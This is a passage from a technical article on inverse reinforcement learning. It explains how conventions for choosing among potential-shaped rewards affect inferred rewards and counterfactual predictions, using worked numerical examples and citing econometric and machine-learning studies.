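| Ordinary optimality | Only if the model is right | Not guaranteed even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | If the agent's most likely actions are exactly the optimal ones | Only if nothing but λ is wrong |
| Entropy-regularized | No simple condition known | Only if nothing but λ is wrong |

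The Boltzmann-rational model does well by the weaker standard because it assigns zero shortfall to the most likely action in each state and a positive shortfall to every less likely one. The exact probabilities affect only the size of the shortfalls, so the model identifies the optimal actions correctly even for an epsilon-greedy agent. The entropy model lacks this guarantee because a soft-optimal agent may often take an action that an ordinary optimizer would reject, if that action leads to states where it can randomize more.

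For example, an agent starts in S and chooses between X and Y, then stays there forever. In X, both actions pay 2 per step. In Y, one action pays 1 per step and the other pays 0. The agent is epsilon-greedy with ε = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, and it chooses evenly between equally good actions. The observer assumes λ = 1 and picks v = 0.

| State | Action | True reward | Probability | Reward under entropy model | Reward under Boltzmann-rational model |
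|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | go to X | 0 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 |
| S | go to Y | 0 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.39 |
| X | first | 2 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| X | second | 2 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| Y | first | 1 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0 |
| Y | second | 0 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.39 |

The true reward favors X, with a discounted total of 18 against 9 for Y. Under the reward from the entropy model, going to X earns −6.46, while going to Y and always taking the first action earns −3.62, so an ordinary optimizer would go to Y. Choosing another v would not help, because shaping preserves the ranking of policies. The Boltzmann-rational model gives 0 for X and −1.39 for Y, so it recovers the right choice.

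The entropy model fails because it treats the agent's indifference in X as a source of value. A soft-optimal agent would collect an entropy bonus worth 6.93 in X and 5.00 in Y, which would be a reason to prefer X whatever the rewards. The observed odds of 4 to 1 imply that X is worth 1.54 more than Y in total. This is less than the 1.93 difference in entropy bonus, so the observer concludes that the rewards are lower in X than in Y.

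Assuming the wrong choice rule can also distort a ranking when every agent prefers the right actions. Suppose an agent with the sparse Tsallis bonus and λ = 1 faces three separate choices that don't affect the future, with reward differences of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.9 between the two options. It picks the better options with probabilities 0.725, 0.75 and 0.95. An observer who assumes an entropy bonus infers differences of 0.97, 1.10 and 2.94. Getting both smaller choices wrong loses 0.95 in true reward, more than the 0.9 lost by getting the largest wrong. The inferred rewards reverse this order, with losses of 2.07 and 2.94.

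### How large the errors can be

These results require exactly the same optimal policies or exactly the same ranking. Skalse and Abate say in the 2022 paper that a nearly correct γ or P would presumably give similar policies, but they leave that question open. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

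Measuring such errors requires a distance between rewards that ignores differences without consequences. In the longer paper on partial identifiability, Skalse and Abate define one by removing shaping and S′-redistribution from both rewards, scaling each to length 1 unless it is zero, and taking half the ordinary distance between the results. This distance ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0 exactly when the rewards rank policies in the same order. It also bounds the loss from optimizing one reward when the other is the true one, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

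By this measure, a tiny change in the policy can cause the largest possible error. If the reward is 0 in A and 0.01 in B, the soft-optimal agent heads for B with probability 0.502. If the reward in B is −0.01 instead, the probability is 0.498. The policies differ by less than half a percentage point, but the rewards put policies in opposite orders, so the distance between the rewards is 1. The scaling exaggerates the practical damage, because an agent that optimized the wrong reward would lose only 0.01 per step.

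Errors from a wrong P or γ are harder to dismiss. They equal γ(P − P̂)v and (γ − γ̂)Pv, and v has no upper limit, so even a very small mistake in P or γ can reverse the optimal policy. The guarantee fails because it must cover every reward the observer might pick from the class. An observer who picks v = 0 makes neither error, as long as she uses the reward in the same environment and with the agent's true discount factor.

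For human demonstrators, the assumptions fail in known ways. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount hyperbolically instead of exponentially and are often sensitive to risk. Misjudging which options a person considered can also cause severe errors. If someone never takes a shortcut because she doesn't know about it, an observer who assumes she does will infer that she strongly dislikes it. Skalse and Abate report more encouraging experiments by Chan and colleagues, in which wrong behaviour models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate.

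## How do methods choose one reward from the class?

Potential shaping leaves one free number v(s) for each state, so any algorithm that returns a single reward must set these numbers. Some algorithms use an explicit rule. In others, the numbers depend on where a numerical optimizer ends up. Cao and colleagues used an optimizer this way, fitting rewards from random starting points, and did not recover the true reward.

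A rule for v can be a convention that picks one member of the class for convenience, or a claim about what the agent values, which could be false. The calculation is the same either way.

### Assuming the reward of one action

The economists' rule fixes the reward of a reference action a₀ in every state. If the observer assumes that this reward is g(s), setting a = a₀ in r = λ log π + v − γPv gives

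v(s) = g(s) − λ log π(a₀|s) + γPv(s,a₀).

Let P_{a₀} be the matrix of transition probabilities when the agent takes a₀ in every state, and let I be the identity matrix. The solution is

v = (I − γP_{a₀})⁻¹ (g − λ log π(a₀|·)).

The inverse exists because γ < 1. Kang reads the equation as an ordinary value equation for an agent that always takes a₀ and receives g − λ log π(a₀|s) at each step. This amount is larger in states where π takes a₀ less often, because better actions must be available there.

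Recall the observer who assumed that "stay" earns 0 in both states of the two-state environment. The formula gives her reward directly. Staying leaves the agent where it is, so each value is ten times the payment for one step: v(A) = 10 × 1.61 = 16.09 and v(B) = 10 × 0.22 = 2.23. The rewards for moving are then

r(A, move) = log 0.8 + 16.09 − 0.9 × 2.23 = 13.86,

r(B, move) = log 0.2 + 2.23 − 0.9 × 16.09 = −13.86.

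The inferred reward fits the policy exactly, but the assumption about staying is false in B, and the true rewards for moving are 0 and 1.54. The observer would conclude that the agent gets a large reward for going to B and a large penalty for leaving, when it is rewarded only for being there.

A different reference action gives a different reward. If "move" earns 0 in both states, staying earns −0.73 in A and 0.73 in B. Kang also allows the reference action to vary by state. If it is "stay" in A and "move" in B, it always leads to A. The reward is then 1.39 for heading to B and 0 for heading to A, which is the shaped reward from the second section.

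Kang calls the reference-action assumption a normalization and not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. For any policy and any g, exactly one reward satisfies the assumption and makes the policy optimal. Data from this environment therefore can't contradict the assumption, so an observer who wants the agent's actual reward needs outside grounds for g. Sometimes she has them, as when a customer who buys nothing may plausibly receive zero reward in every state.

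If g is too high by the same constant in every state, the whole reward is too high by that constant, which hardly matters. But if the error varies between states, as it did for "stay", it also distorts the rewards of the other actions.

### Setting every value to zero

Choosing v = 0 gives r = λ log π. This convention is convenient because the observer needs only the policy. Taken literally, it would mean that the agent values all states equally, which is false in the two-state environment.

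*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) sets λ = 1 and starts from the reward log π. This reward is a solution if the only requirement is that its soft-optimal policy make the recorded actions most likely. The observer can find it by *behaviour cloning*, which means training a classifier to predict the agent's action from the state. A good fit to the recorded behaviour is therefore no evidence that an IRL method has learned more about the reward than behaviour cloning would.

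### Fixing an average over actions

The same 2025 paper replaces the reference action with a reference policy μ(a|s), and requires the average reward under μ to equal a chosen function of the state:

Σₐ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

If μ always picks the same action, this is the reference-action rule. If μ is uniform and g = 0, the rewards in each state sum to zero. In the two-state environment, that gives a reward of 0.69 for heading to B and −0.69 for heading to A.

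Averaging r = λ log π + v − γPv over μ gives a linear equation for v again. Its solution is v = −W, where W(s) is the ordinary discounted value of following μ when the reward is λ log π − g. Let Q^μ(s,a) be the corresponding value after first taking action a. Then

r(s,a) = Q^μ(s,a) − W(s) + g(s).

So once the observer has estimated the policy, the inverse problem becomes the familiar problem of evaluating a fixed policy with a known reward. The paper's method, GenPQR, does this in two stages:

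1. Train a classifier on the recorded states and actions to estimate log π.
2. Start with Q^μ = 0. For each recorded transition from s to s′ under action a, compute the target log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ Σ_b μ(b|s′)Q^μ(s′,b). Fit a regression that predicts these targets from s and a, use it as the new Q^μ, and repeat.

The regressions average over the recorded next states, so the observer does not need to estimate the transition probabilities separately. Changing the normalization requires rerunning only the second stage, because every reward in the class has the same log π.

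An earlier method, DeepPQR (Geng et al., 2020), uses a single reference action and learns its value only from the transitions in which the agent took that action. The 2025 paper compares DeepPQR with GenPQR on simulated data, using the same policy estimate for both. With 200 trajectories, in which the reference action appeared 311 times, the mean squared error of the reward was 2.60 for DeepPQR and 0.91 for GenPQR. With 2,500 trajectories and a more common reference action, the errors were 0.70 and 0.60. When the number of actions increased to 40, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 and GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

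In these simulations, the true reward of the reference action was zero, so the comparison measures how well each method estimates the normalized reward. The errors would not measure this if the normalization were false.

The choice of μ also affects the estimation error. The paper's bound grows with the square root of the largest ratio μ(a|s)/π(a|s). In the two-state environment, this ratio is 5 if μ always stays, 2.5 if μ is uniform and 1 if μ is the agent's own policy.

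Another advantage of taking μ = π is that the observer may be able to measure g. If a second dataset records the states the agent visited and the rewards it received, but not its actions, the average reward in each state is g(s). In the two-state environment, these averages are 0 in A and 1.54 in B. Together with the policy, they determine all four rewards, even though neither dataset shows which action earned which reward. Because g is measured here, the resulting reward is the true one if the agent is soft-optimal.

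The 2025 paper tested this with 20 actions and 2,500 trajectories without rewards. With 100 additional trajectories of states and rewards, using the measured averages was about as accurate as GenPQR with a reference action whose reward was correctly assumed to be zero. With 5,000 additional trajectories, using the measured averages gave a mean squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR.

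### Choosing the smallest reward

Belomestny and colleagues choose the reward that is smallest in the least-squares sense. Among all functions f of the state, they find the one that minimizes

E[ (λ log π(a|s) + f(s) − γPf(s,a))² ],

where the expectation weights states and actions by how often the agent visits them in the long run. The solution is unique because h − γPh is never zero unless h is. Geometrically, the potential-shaping terms form a flat subspace, and the method subtracts from λ log π its projection onto that subspace.

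In the two-state environment, the agent spends 20% of its time in A and 80% in B. The minimum is at f(A) = 4.45 and f(B) = 5.14, and the rewards are −1.16 for staying in A, −0.40 for moving to B, 0.29 for staying in B and −0.47 for moving to A. Weighted by visits, these rewards average to zero. This is always true of the least-squares solution, because adding a constant to the reward is a kind of shaping, so the minimization removes any nonzero average.

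This rule is purely a convention, since there is no reason to think that agents have the smallest rewards consistent with their behaviour. Belomestny and colleagues accept this, and their error bounds limit the distance between the estimate and the reward the rule selects. With unlimited data, the estimated reward for staying in B would converge to 0.29, although the true reward is 1.54.

The least-squares convention is a projection, which cannot increase the size of an error, so an error in λ log π causes at most an equal error in the reward by the same weighted measure. Under the reference-action rule, the largest error in any entry of the reward can be up to 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in λ log π, a factor of 20 when γ = 0.9. For example, if the observer estimates the probability of staying in A as 0.22 instead of 0.20, her log probabilities in A are off by less than 0.1, but under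 this rule v(A) falls from 16.09 to 15.14 and her reward for moving to B falls by 0.98. The least-squares reward changes by at most 0.02, measured by the root mean square. This bound assumes that the observer knows the transition probabilities and the long-run frequencies. When she has to estimate these too, Belomestny and colleagues add a separate error term for each approximation.

They also sketch a version that uses prior knowledge. The observer lists features that she believes make up the reward, and the method finds the member of the class closest to a weighted sum of them. In the two-state environment, with one feature for being in A and another for being in B, this distance is zero, and the method recovers the true reward up to a constant. If no weighted sum fits the policy, the distance is positive, so the data can contradict her belief about the features, which isn't true of the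 choice of a reference action.

### Learning the potential with a classifier

In adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine proposed in 2018, one model generates behaviour and another tries to tell it from the demonstrator's. Kang describes the version with λ = 1. The method gives each transition a score

f(s,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where g is meant to be the reward and h the potential. A classifier assigns a transition the probability exp(f)/(exp(f) + π̂(a|s)) of coming from the demonstrator, where π̂ is the policy currently being trained. Training alternates between the two. The classifier adjusts g and h to tell the two sources apart, and the policy π̂ maximizes the log odds that its transitions came from the demonstrator. These log odds are f − log π̂, so the policy is maximizing f plus an entropy bonus.

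If training succeeds, π̂ matches the demonstrator's policy π and the classifier gives every transition a probability of one half. The score must then equal log π, so in a deterministic environment

g(s) = log π(a|s) + h(s) − γh(s′).

This is the inversion formula with h in place of v, where h is chosen so that the remaining reward g does not depend on the action. In the two-state environment, the two equations for A give h(B) − h(A) = (ln 4)/0.9 = 1.54, and g is 1.54 higher in B than in A, as it should be.

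If g may depend on the action, the rule no longer selects a single reward. Any h then has a matching g that gives the same score, so adding a potential term to the classifier does not separate reward from shaping.

Fu, Luo and Levine claimed that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic, and the dynamics are *decomposable*. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state, and the dynamics are decomposable if these links connect all the states. Kang's proof also requires that every state be reachable from some state in one step and that training reach its ideal end point.

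The proof takes the difference Δ between h and the true soft value V. Subtracting the soft Bellman equation from the equation for g gives

g(s) − r(s) = Δ(s) − γΔ(s′).

The left-hand side is the same for every action, so Δ must be equal at any two states that the agent can reach from s. Chaining these equalities shows that Δ is a constant c everywhere, and g = r + (1 − γ)c.

The chessboard from the earlier section on constant rewards fails this test because the squares a piece can reach in one move all have the same colour. Δ can then be one constant on black squares and another on white ones, so the reward for one colour relative to the other remains undetermined.

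With random transitions, links between states are not enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Suppose that in each of three states X, Y and Z, one action leads to Z and the other leads to X or Y with equal probability. All three states are linked. But if the reward is 1 higher in X and 1 lower in Y, the second action has the same average value, and the agent's choices don't change. Cao and colleagues generalize the 2018 result by giving necessary and sufficient conditions for identifying rewards that do not depend on the action. It follows from their main theorem that such a reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the only functions h for which Ph(s,a) is the same for every action in each state are constants.

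Random transitions also complicate training, because the score depends on the state the agent reached and log π does not. There may therefore be no g and h that make the two equal on every transition. Kang cites a 2024 variant by Zhan, Wu and co-authors that replaces h(s′) with its average under a learned model of the dynamics. This makes an exact match possible again but does not change the identification problem.

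The assumption that the reward depends only on the state is a claim about the agent, and like the claim about features, it can conflict with the data. In the two-state environment, it implies that the agent has the same odds of heading for B from both states.

### What every choice agrees on

The table compares the rewards for the two-state environment. The last two columns give the discounted reward, without the entropy bonus, of two simple policies starting from A.

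| Rule | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Always head for B | Always head for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 13.86 | 0 |
| "Stay" earns 0 | 0 | 13.86 | 0 | −13.86 | 13.86 | 0 |
| "Move" earns 0 | −0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 6.57 | −7.30 |
| v = 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −2.23 | −16.09 |
| Rewards sum to zero | −0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 6.93 | −6.93 |
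| Least squares | −1.16 | −0.40 | 0.29 | −0.47 | 2.22 | −11.64 |

Always heading for B is worth 13.86 more than always heading for A in every row. The gap between any two policies is the same under every rule because shaping shifts their values equally. An observer who only wants to compare policies in the same environment can therefore use log π as the reward and skip the normalization, as van der Laan and colleagues recommend. They also construct confidence intervals for such comparisons.

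The rules also lead to the same predictions about some changes in behaviour. van der Laan and colleagues consider an agent that starts to choose more or less randomly, or that loses some of its options, such as a patient whose clinic withdraws a treatment. If the discount factor and the consequences of the remaining actions stay the same, every reward in the class implies the same new policy. For instance, each row of the table implies that at a temperature of 2 the agent heads for B with probability 0.67.

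The answers to other questions depend on the rule used to choose v. The soft value of B is 1.54 higher than that of A under the true reward, 0.69 higher under the least-squares reward, and 13.86 lower under the reward with "stay" set to 0. An observer therefore cannot learn from the policy whether the agent is better off in B, or whether it likes moving for its own sake. Any predictions she makes for an environment with different dynamics also depend on the rule.

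## Does the recovered reward predict behaviour in a changed environment?

In general, the recovered reward does not predict behaviour in a changed environment. Potential shaping adds h − γPh to the reward, where P describes the dynamics of the environment in which the agent was observed. If the dynamics change, the added term stays the same, but the future values no longer offset it. Two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy in the old environment can therefore have different soft-optimal policies in the new one.

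An observer needs a reward mainly to predict what the agent would do in a new environment, since the policy already describes what it does in the one she has seen. Cao and colleagues motivate their paper with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of policy evaluation. Lucas argued that people's decision rules change when their conditions change, so a model fitted to past behaviour can mislead a government about the effects of a new policy.

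### When "move" stops working

Suppose that something blocks the way out of A in the two-state environment, so that "move" in A now leaves the agent in A. "Move" still works in B, and the agent knows about the change. Both actions in A now lead to the same future, so the odds between them depend only on their immediate rewards. With λ = 1, the odds of "move" against "stay" are

exp(r(A, move) − r(A, stay)).

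The true reward is 0 for both actions, so the agent chooses "move" with probability 0.5. Under r = log π, the rewards are log 0.8 for moving and log 0.2 for staying, so the predicted probability of moving is still 0.8. Under the reward from v = (0, 10), the rewards are −9.22 for moving and −1.61 for staying, so the predicted probability of moving is about 0.0005.

The table adds the other rewards from the previous section, all of which fit the original policy exactly. The last column gives the probability of leaving B, from which there is now no way back.

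| Reward | "Move" in A, exit blocked | "Move" in B, exit from A blocked |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| v = 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| v = (0, 10) | 0.0005 | 0.000001 |
| "Stay" earns 0 | 0.999999 | 0.99998 |
| "Move" earns 0 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Rewards sum to zero | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Least squares | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The reward that sets "stay" to 0 gives the strangest prediction. With the exit from A blocked, the agent can collect the 13.86 for moving at every step by trying to leave A and failing, so it would leave B at once to get to A. The agent with the true reward would almost never leave B.

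Under the rewards that fit the original policy, the predicted odds of "move" in A are 4 exp(−0.9(v(B) − v(A))), which can be any positive number. The original policy therefore doesn't constrain this choice.

### Which changes in the dynamics are harmless

Let P′ be the new dynamics. If two rewards differ by h − γPh, we can split the difference into two parts:

h − γPh = (h − γP′h) + γ(P′h − Ph).

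The first part is potential shaping in the new environment, so it leaves the optimal policy there unchanged. The second part changes the incentives. In the example it is zero except for "move" in A, where it equals 0.9(h(A) − h(B)). When the reward recovered from v = (0, 10) is compared with the true reward, h(B) − h(A) = 10 − 1.54 = 8.46, so the recovered reward makes moving look worse by 0.9 × 8.46 = 7.61.

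The second part is harmless if it happens to be shaping in the new environment too. To find out when this is true for every h, write P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. For each h there must be some k with (I − γP_a)h = (I − γP′_a)k for all actions a. The equation for a reference action a₀ determines k, and substituting this k into the other equations gives the condition

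(I − γP_a)(I − γP_{a₀})⁻¹ = (I − γP′_a)(I − γP′_{a₀})⁻¹ for every a.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues obtain this condition as a special case of a general theorem. They credit the first proofs for changed transitions to Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and to Norets and Tang. If the discount factor changes to γ′, the same condition applies with γ′ in place of γ on the right.

This condition is very restrictive. In the two-state environment, with "stay" as the reference, the matrix on the left for "move" has 10 on the diagonal and −9 elsewhere. Only the original transition probabilities give this matrix, so any change in the dynamics makes some prediction depend on v. The condition holds if the agent's actions affect the next state neither before nor after the change, because both sides are then the identity matrix.

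Defining the shaping on transitions avoids the problem, since h(s) − γh(s′) is a shaping term in every environment. The shaped reward from the second section gives 1.39 for heading to B and nothing for heading to A. If the agent receives the 1.39 on arriving in B, it gets nothing for a failed attempt and chooses "move" in the blocked state with probability 0.5, as under the true reward. If it receives the 1.39 for the attempt, it chooses "move" with probability 0.8.

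Adamczyk and colleagues write the class of fitting rewards on transitions, as λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γv(s′) when the prior policy is uniform and constants are ignored. Every choice of v then leads to the same prediction for the blocked state, a probability of 0.8 of trying to move, but this prediction is wrong. With v equal to the true value function, for example, the reward matches the true one on average in the original environment, yet it gives 1.39 for a failed move and 0 for staying. The predictions are consistent because the observer has assumed that the agent's reward includes λ log π whatever the dynamics, and this assumption doesn't help the observer find the true reward.

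### Which predictions don't depend on the choice

Economists call a prediction about changed conditions a *counterfactual*. A counterfactual is identified if every reward that fits the observed behaviour leads to the same new behaviour. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for identification that covers almost any change to the model, as long as the new rewards are a differentiable function of the old ones. The results for the most common cases are below.

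| Change | Do all fitting rewards predict the same new policy? |
|---|---|
| Add a known amount to each reward, which may differ by state and action | Yes |
| Multiply every reward by the same known positive number | Yes |
| Remove an action without changing what the others lead to | Yes |
| Change some rewards by a percentage | Only under restrictive conditions on the dynamics |
| Give one group of agents another group's rewards for every action | Yes if both groups face the same dynamics, otherwise rarely |
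| Add a new action | Only if its rewards and transitions are suitable combinations of existing ones |
| Change the dynamics or the discount factor | Only if the matrix condition above holds |

The first answer follows from the definition of shaping. If two rewards differ by h − γPh and we add the same amounts to both, they still differ by h − γPh. Suppose we subtract 1 from the agent's reward for every move in the two-state environment. All the rewards in the earlier table then imply that it leaves A with probability 0.74 instead of 0.8, and B with probability 0.04 instead of 0.2.

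Removing an option is also safe, but blocking an exit while the option remains available is not. If we delete "move" from the agent's choices in A, every fitting reward implies that the agent leaves B about once in a million visits. If "move" remains available in A but fails, the predictions for leaving B range from almost never to almost always.

Percentage changes cause trouble because their size depends on the level of the reward, which shaping alters. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give the example of a firm that decides each period whether to be in a market, paying an entry cost when it enters and receiving a scrap value for its equipment when it leaves. Analysts can't identify all these amounts from the firm's choices, so they often set one to zero. If they wrongly set the scrap value to zero, entering looks less attractive than it is, and the model needs a low or even negative entry cost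 to explain why firms enter. Cutting a negative cost by 10% raises it, so the model can predict that a 10% subsidy discourages entry. A fixed-sum subsidy would not have this problem.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues find a similar reversal in data on American farmland. An existing model of whether owners plant crops had set some of the costs of switching between uses to zero. They added resale prices of land, which they treat as a measure of the value function. These prices provide information that choices alone do not, and using them, they rejected the zero costs. The two versions of the model imply the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, which resembles a tax on fertilizer.

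An analyst who knows more about the form of the reward can predict behaviour under some changes in the dynamics. For instance, a firm's profit may depend in a known way on market demand, with a few unknown weights. If demand varies enough, the analyst can recover those weights from the firm's choices and predict how it would respond to more volatile demand, without knowing its entry cost. Kalouptsidi and colleagues conclude that most published predictions of this kind are identified, as long as the assumed form is right.

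Predicting welfare requires more than predicting behaviour. For the charge on moving, we can predict both, because shaping raises the value of a state by h(s) before and after the change and so cancels. The charge lowers the value of A by 2.52 under every reward that fits. But if we double every reward, shaping adds 2h(s) after the change and no longer cancels. All the rewards that fit still imply the same new policy, but they give different values for how much the agent gains.

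### Bounds where there is no single answer

In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026) suggest reporting the range of predictions that the data and a few mild assumptions allow. Suppose the observer of the two-state environment assumes only that the reward for moving in A is negative and no lower than −1. Then the probability of choosing "move" in the blocked state lies between 0.27 and 0.5.

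In larger models the range has no such simple formula. The possible new policies form a connected set, and the analyst can calculate its dimension from the rank of a matrix she knows. For a single number, such as average welfare, the range is an interval under mild conditions, and she can find its ends by minimizing and maximizing that number over all the rewards that fit.

A 2007 study compared subsidies for exporting firms and found that subsidies on export revenue had the highest net return and subsidies on entry costs the lowest. A later reanalysis found that this ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but only if the scrap value is the same in every state. If it can vary, subsidies on entry costs may have the highest net return.

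### Two policies for one reward

Further evidence about the same reward can narrow the class itself. Suppose the observer sees two agents with the same reward r(s,a) and the same temperature. The first faces dynamics P₁ with discount factor γ₁, and the second faces P₂ with γ₂. They could also be one agent seen before and after a change. The inversion formula holds for each policy, so

r = λ log π₁ + v₁ − γ₁P₁v₁ = λ log π₂ + v₂ − γ₂P₂v₂.

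Rearranging gives a system of linear equations for the two unknown value functions:

λ log(π₁/π₂) = γ₁P₁v₁ − γ₂P₂v₂ − (v₁ − v₂).

This is equation (9) in the published paper by Cao and colleagues, but it has a misprint there. Both sums contain the first agent's value function, when the second sum should contain the second agent's. Their condition on the two environments is written correctly, so their result is unaffected.

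A change to the reward is now undetectable only if it is potential shaping in both environments. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the equation

w₁ − γ₁P₁w₁ = w₂ − γ₂P₂w₂ for all states and actions

forces at least one of the functions w₁ and w₂ to be constant. The other is then constant too. If w₁ = c, the equation for w₂ has only one solution, by the contraction argument, and that is the constant (1 − γ₁)c/(1 − γ₂). Their Theorem 2 says that if the pair is value-distinguishing, either no reward is consistent with both policies or the reward is determined up to an added constant.

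The blocked exit gives such a pair. In the original environment, the shaping terms for the two actions in A differ by 0.9(h(A) − h(B)). In the blocked environment, both actions lead to A, so shaping adds the same amount to each. A change that is shaping in both must therefore have h(A) = h(B). If the agent chooses "stay" and "move" equally often after the exit closes, the two rewards in A are equal, so v(B) − v(A) = (ln 4)/0.9 = 1.54. This gives the true reward up to a constant.

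With two policies we can also refute the model, which we could not do with one. In the two-state environment, the policies give four separate probabilities, but the reward has only three unknown entries once we set the constant aside.

### Changing only the discount factor

Suppose the second agent has the same reward and dynamics as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. Its value gap between B and A is also 1.54, because the same two futures are available from either state. It chooses B with probability 0.68, since the odds are exp(0.5 × 1.54) = 2.16 to 1.

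The observer sees 0.8 and 0.68. Let x be the first agent's value gap between B and A, and y the second's. Two of the reward differences in the table of four rewards are

r(A, move) − r(A, stay) = 1.39 − 0.9x = 0.77 − 0.5y,

r(B, stay) − r(A, stay) = 1.39 + 0.1x = 0.77 + 0.5y.

Subtracting the first line from the second gives x = y. Then 0.4x = 0.62, so x = 1.54 (calculated from unrounded values). The first difference is 0 and the second is 1.54, as in the true reward. From these differences, the observer can correctly predict that the agent will choose "move" half the time when the exit is blocked. If the second agent's odds of heading for B had been different from A than from B, no common reward would have fitted, since the first agent's odds are the same from both.

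A second discount factor isn't always enough. Suppose w₁ and w₂ give the same change in reward under the two discount factors. Collecting the terms that contain P gives

w₁ − w₂ = P(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂).

Since w₁ − w₂ doesn't depend on the action, the function z = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must have the same expected next value under every action. Conversely, any z with this property gives a pair w₁ and w₂, found by solving γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ = z and w₁ − w₂ = Pz. The reward is therefore determined up to a constant exactly when only constant functions have the same expected next value under every action. Rolland and colleagues state this as a rank condition and point out that it is the same condition under which one policy identifies a reward that doesn't depend on the action, provided such a reward exists.

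The three-state environment from the section on constant rewards fails the test. The agent can go from A to B or C, but must go from B to A and from C to B. If z is equal in B and C, its expected next value in each state is the same under every action. For agents with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, neither policy changes if the reward increases by 1.45 for going from A to B, by 1 for going from A to C and by 0.45 in C, and decreases by 1.4 in B. This change is shaping by (1, −0.5, 0) for the first agent and by (1, −0.9, 0) for the second.

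Cao and colleagues tested a second discount factor in the random environment where their optimizer had fitted the policy but missed the true reward. They added the policy that the same reward produces at γ = 0.25 to the one at γ = 0.95, and asked the optimizer for one reward and two value functions that fit both. It recovered the true reward up to a constant from each of the same six starting points, with errors about ten times smaller than before. It fitted the policies less closely than in the first experiment, with errors of about 0.001 instead of 0.0001, so a closer fit does not explain the better reward.

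The two discount factors in this experiment are far apart, which limits the effect of estimation errors. In the two-state example, the value gap equals the difference between the two agents' log odds divided by γ₁ − γ₂. An error of 0.01 in the estimated log odds therefore shifts the gap by 0.025 if the discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5, but by 1 if they are 0.9 and 0.89. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, the stability of the answer depends on the linear system's conditioning, measured by the ratio of its largest singular value to its second smallest. The smallest is always zero because of the free constant.

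### A rank test for several experts

The definition of a value-distinguishing pair is awkward to check directly, so Rolland and colleagues restate it as a condition on the rank of a matrix. They stack the matrices I − γ₁P₁ for all actions in one column of blocks and put the matrices I − γ₂P₂ next to them. The resulting matrix has a row for each state-action pair and 2|S| columns. Two experts identify the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For three experts, the corresponding matrix must have rank 3|S| − 1.

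In the two-state environment with discount factors 0.9 and 0.5, the matrix is 4 × 4 and has rank 3, so it passes the test. Rolland and colleagues also ran the test on 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, similar to those of Cao and colleagues, who had not checked their own condition in their experiment. The rank was 35 every time, as required. Two noisy 10 × 10 grids with the same discount factor but different probabilities of a move going astray also passed.

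In practice, the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can make the estimated matrix pass the rank test when the true one fails. Rolland and colleagues show that if each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the true test matrix passes whenever the second smallest singular value of the estimated test matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. They write "eigenvalue", but the test matrix need not be square.

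Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward can't be identified from any number of experts if the state includes an *exogenous* variable, meaning one the agent can't influence. For example, if the state includes the weather, a bonus for sunny days has the same expected total under every policy. The bonus is therefore potential shaping in every environment where the agent can't influence the weather, even if the climate differs between them, so observing more experts can't reveal it.

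This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent still can't influence the weather in the new environment. Rolland and colleagues therefore ask only whether all rewards that fit two experts lead to an optimal policy in a third environment. They do if and only if observing a third expert there would add no information about the reward. Equivalently, adding the third environment must raise the rank of the matrix by exactly |S|. Kalouptsidi and colleagues' condition for a change in the dynamics is the special case with one observed expert.

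Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The state includes the wind direction, which the agent can't control, so the reward remained ambiguous. Once they had four experts, each acting under a different wind distribution, adding more did not reduce the ambiguity further. Any reward that fitted those four experts gave the optimal policy under new winds.

Rolland and colleagues also used a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The model has 400 states, from 20 levels of capital and 20 of productivity. Two versions with different volatility gave a matrix of rank 552, far short of the 799 needed to identify the reward up to a constant. Yet every reward that fitted both versions correctly predicted the firm's investment in a third version, in which productivity was at least fifteen times as volatile. When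 they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the policies from the first two versions determined it exactly, including the constant, because no weighted sum of those three features is the same in every state.

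## What does an equilibrium reveal about the rewards of several agents?

When several agents act in the same environment, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. An observer can apply the inversion formula to one agent at a time by treating the others as part of its environment. But an agent's choices show only how good each of its actions is on average over the others' behaviour, which leaves much of its reward undetermined.

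### Quantal response equilibrium

Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare, without seeing the other's choice. Each receives 3 if both choose the stag, 1 if both choose the hare, and 0 if they choose differently. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. This game has three equilibria: both hunters always choose the stag, both always choose the hare, or each independently chooses the stag with probability 1/4.

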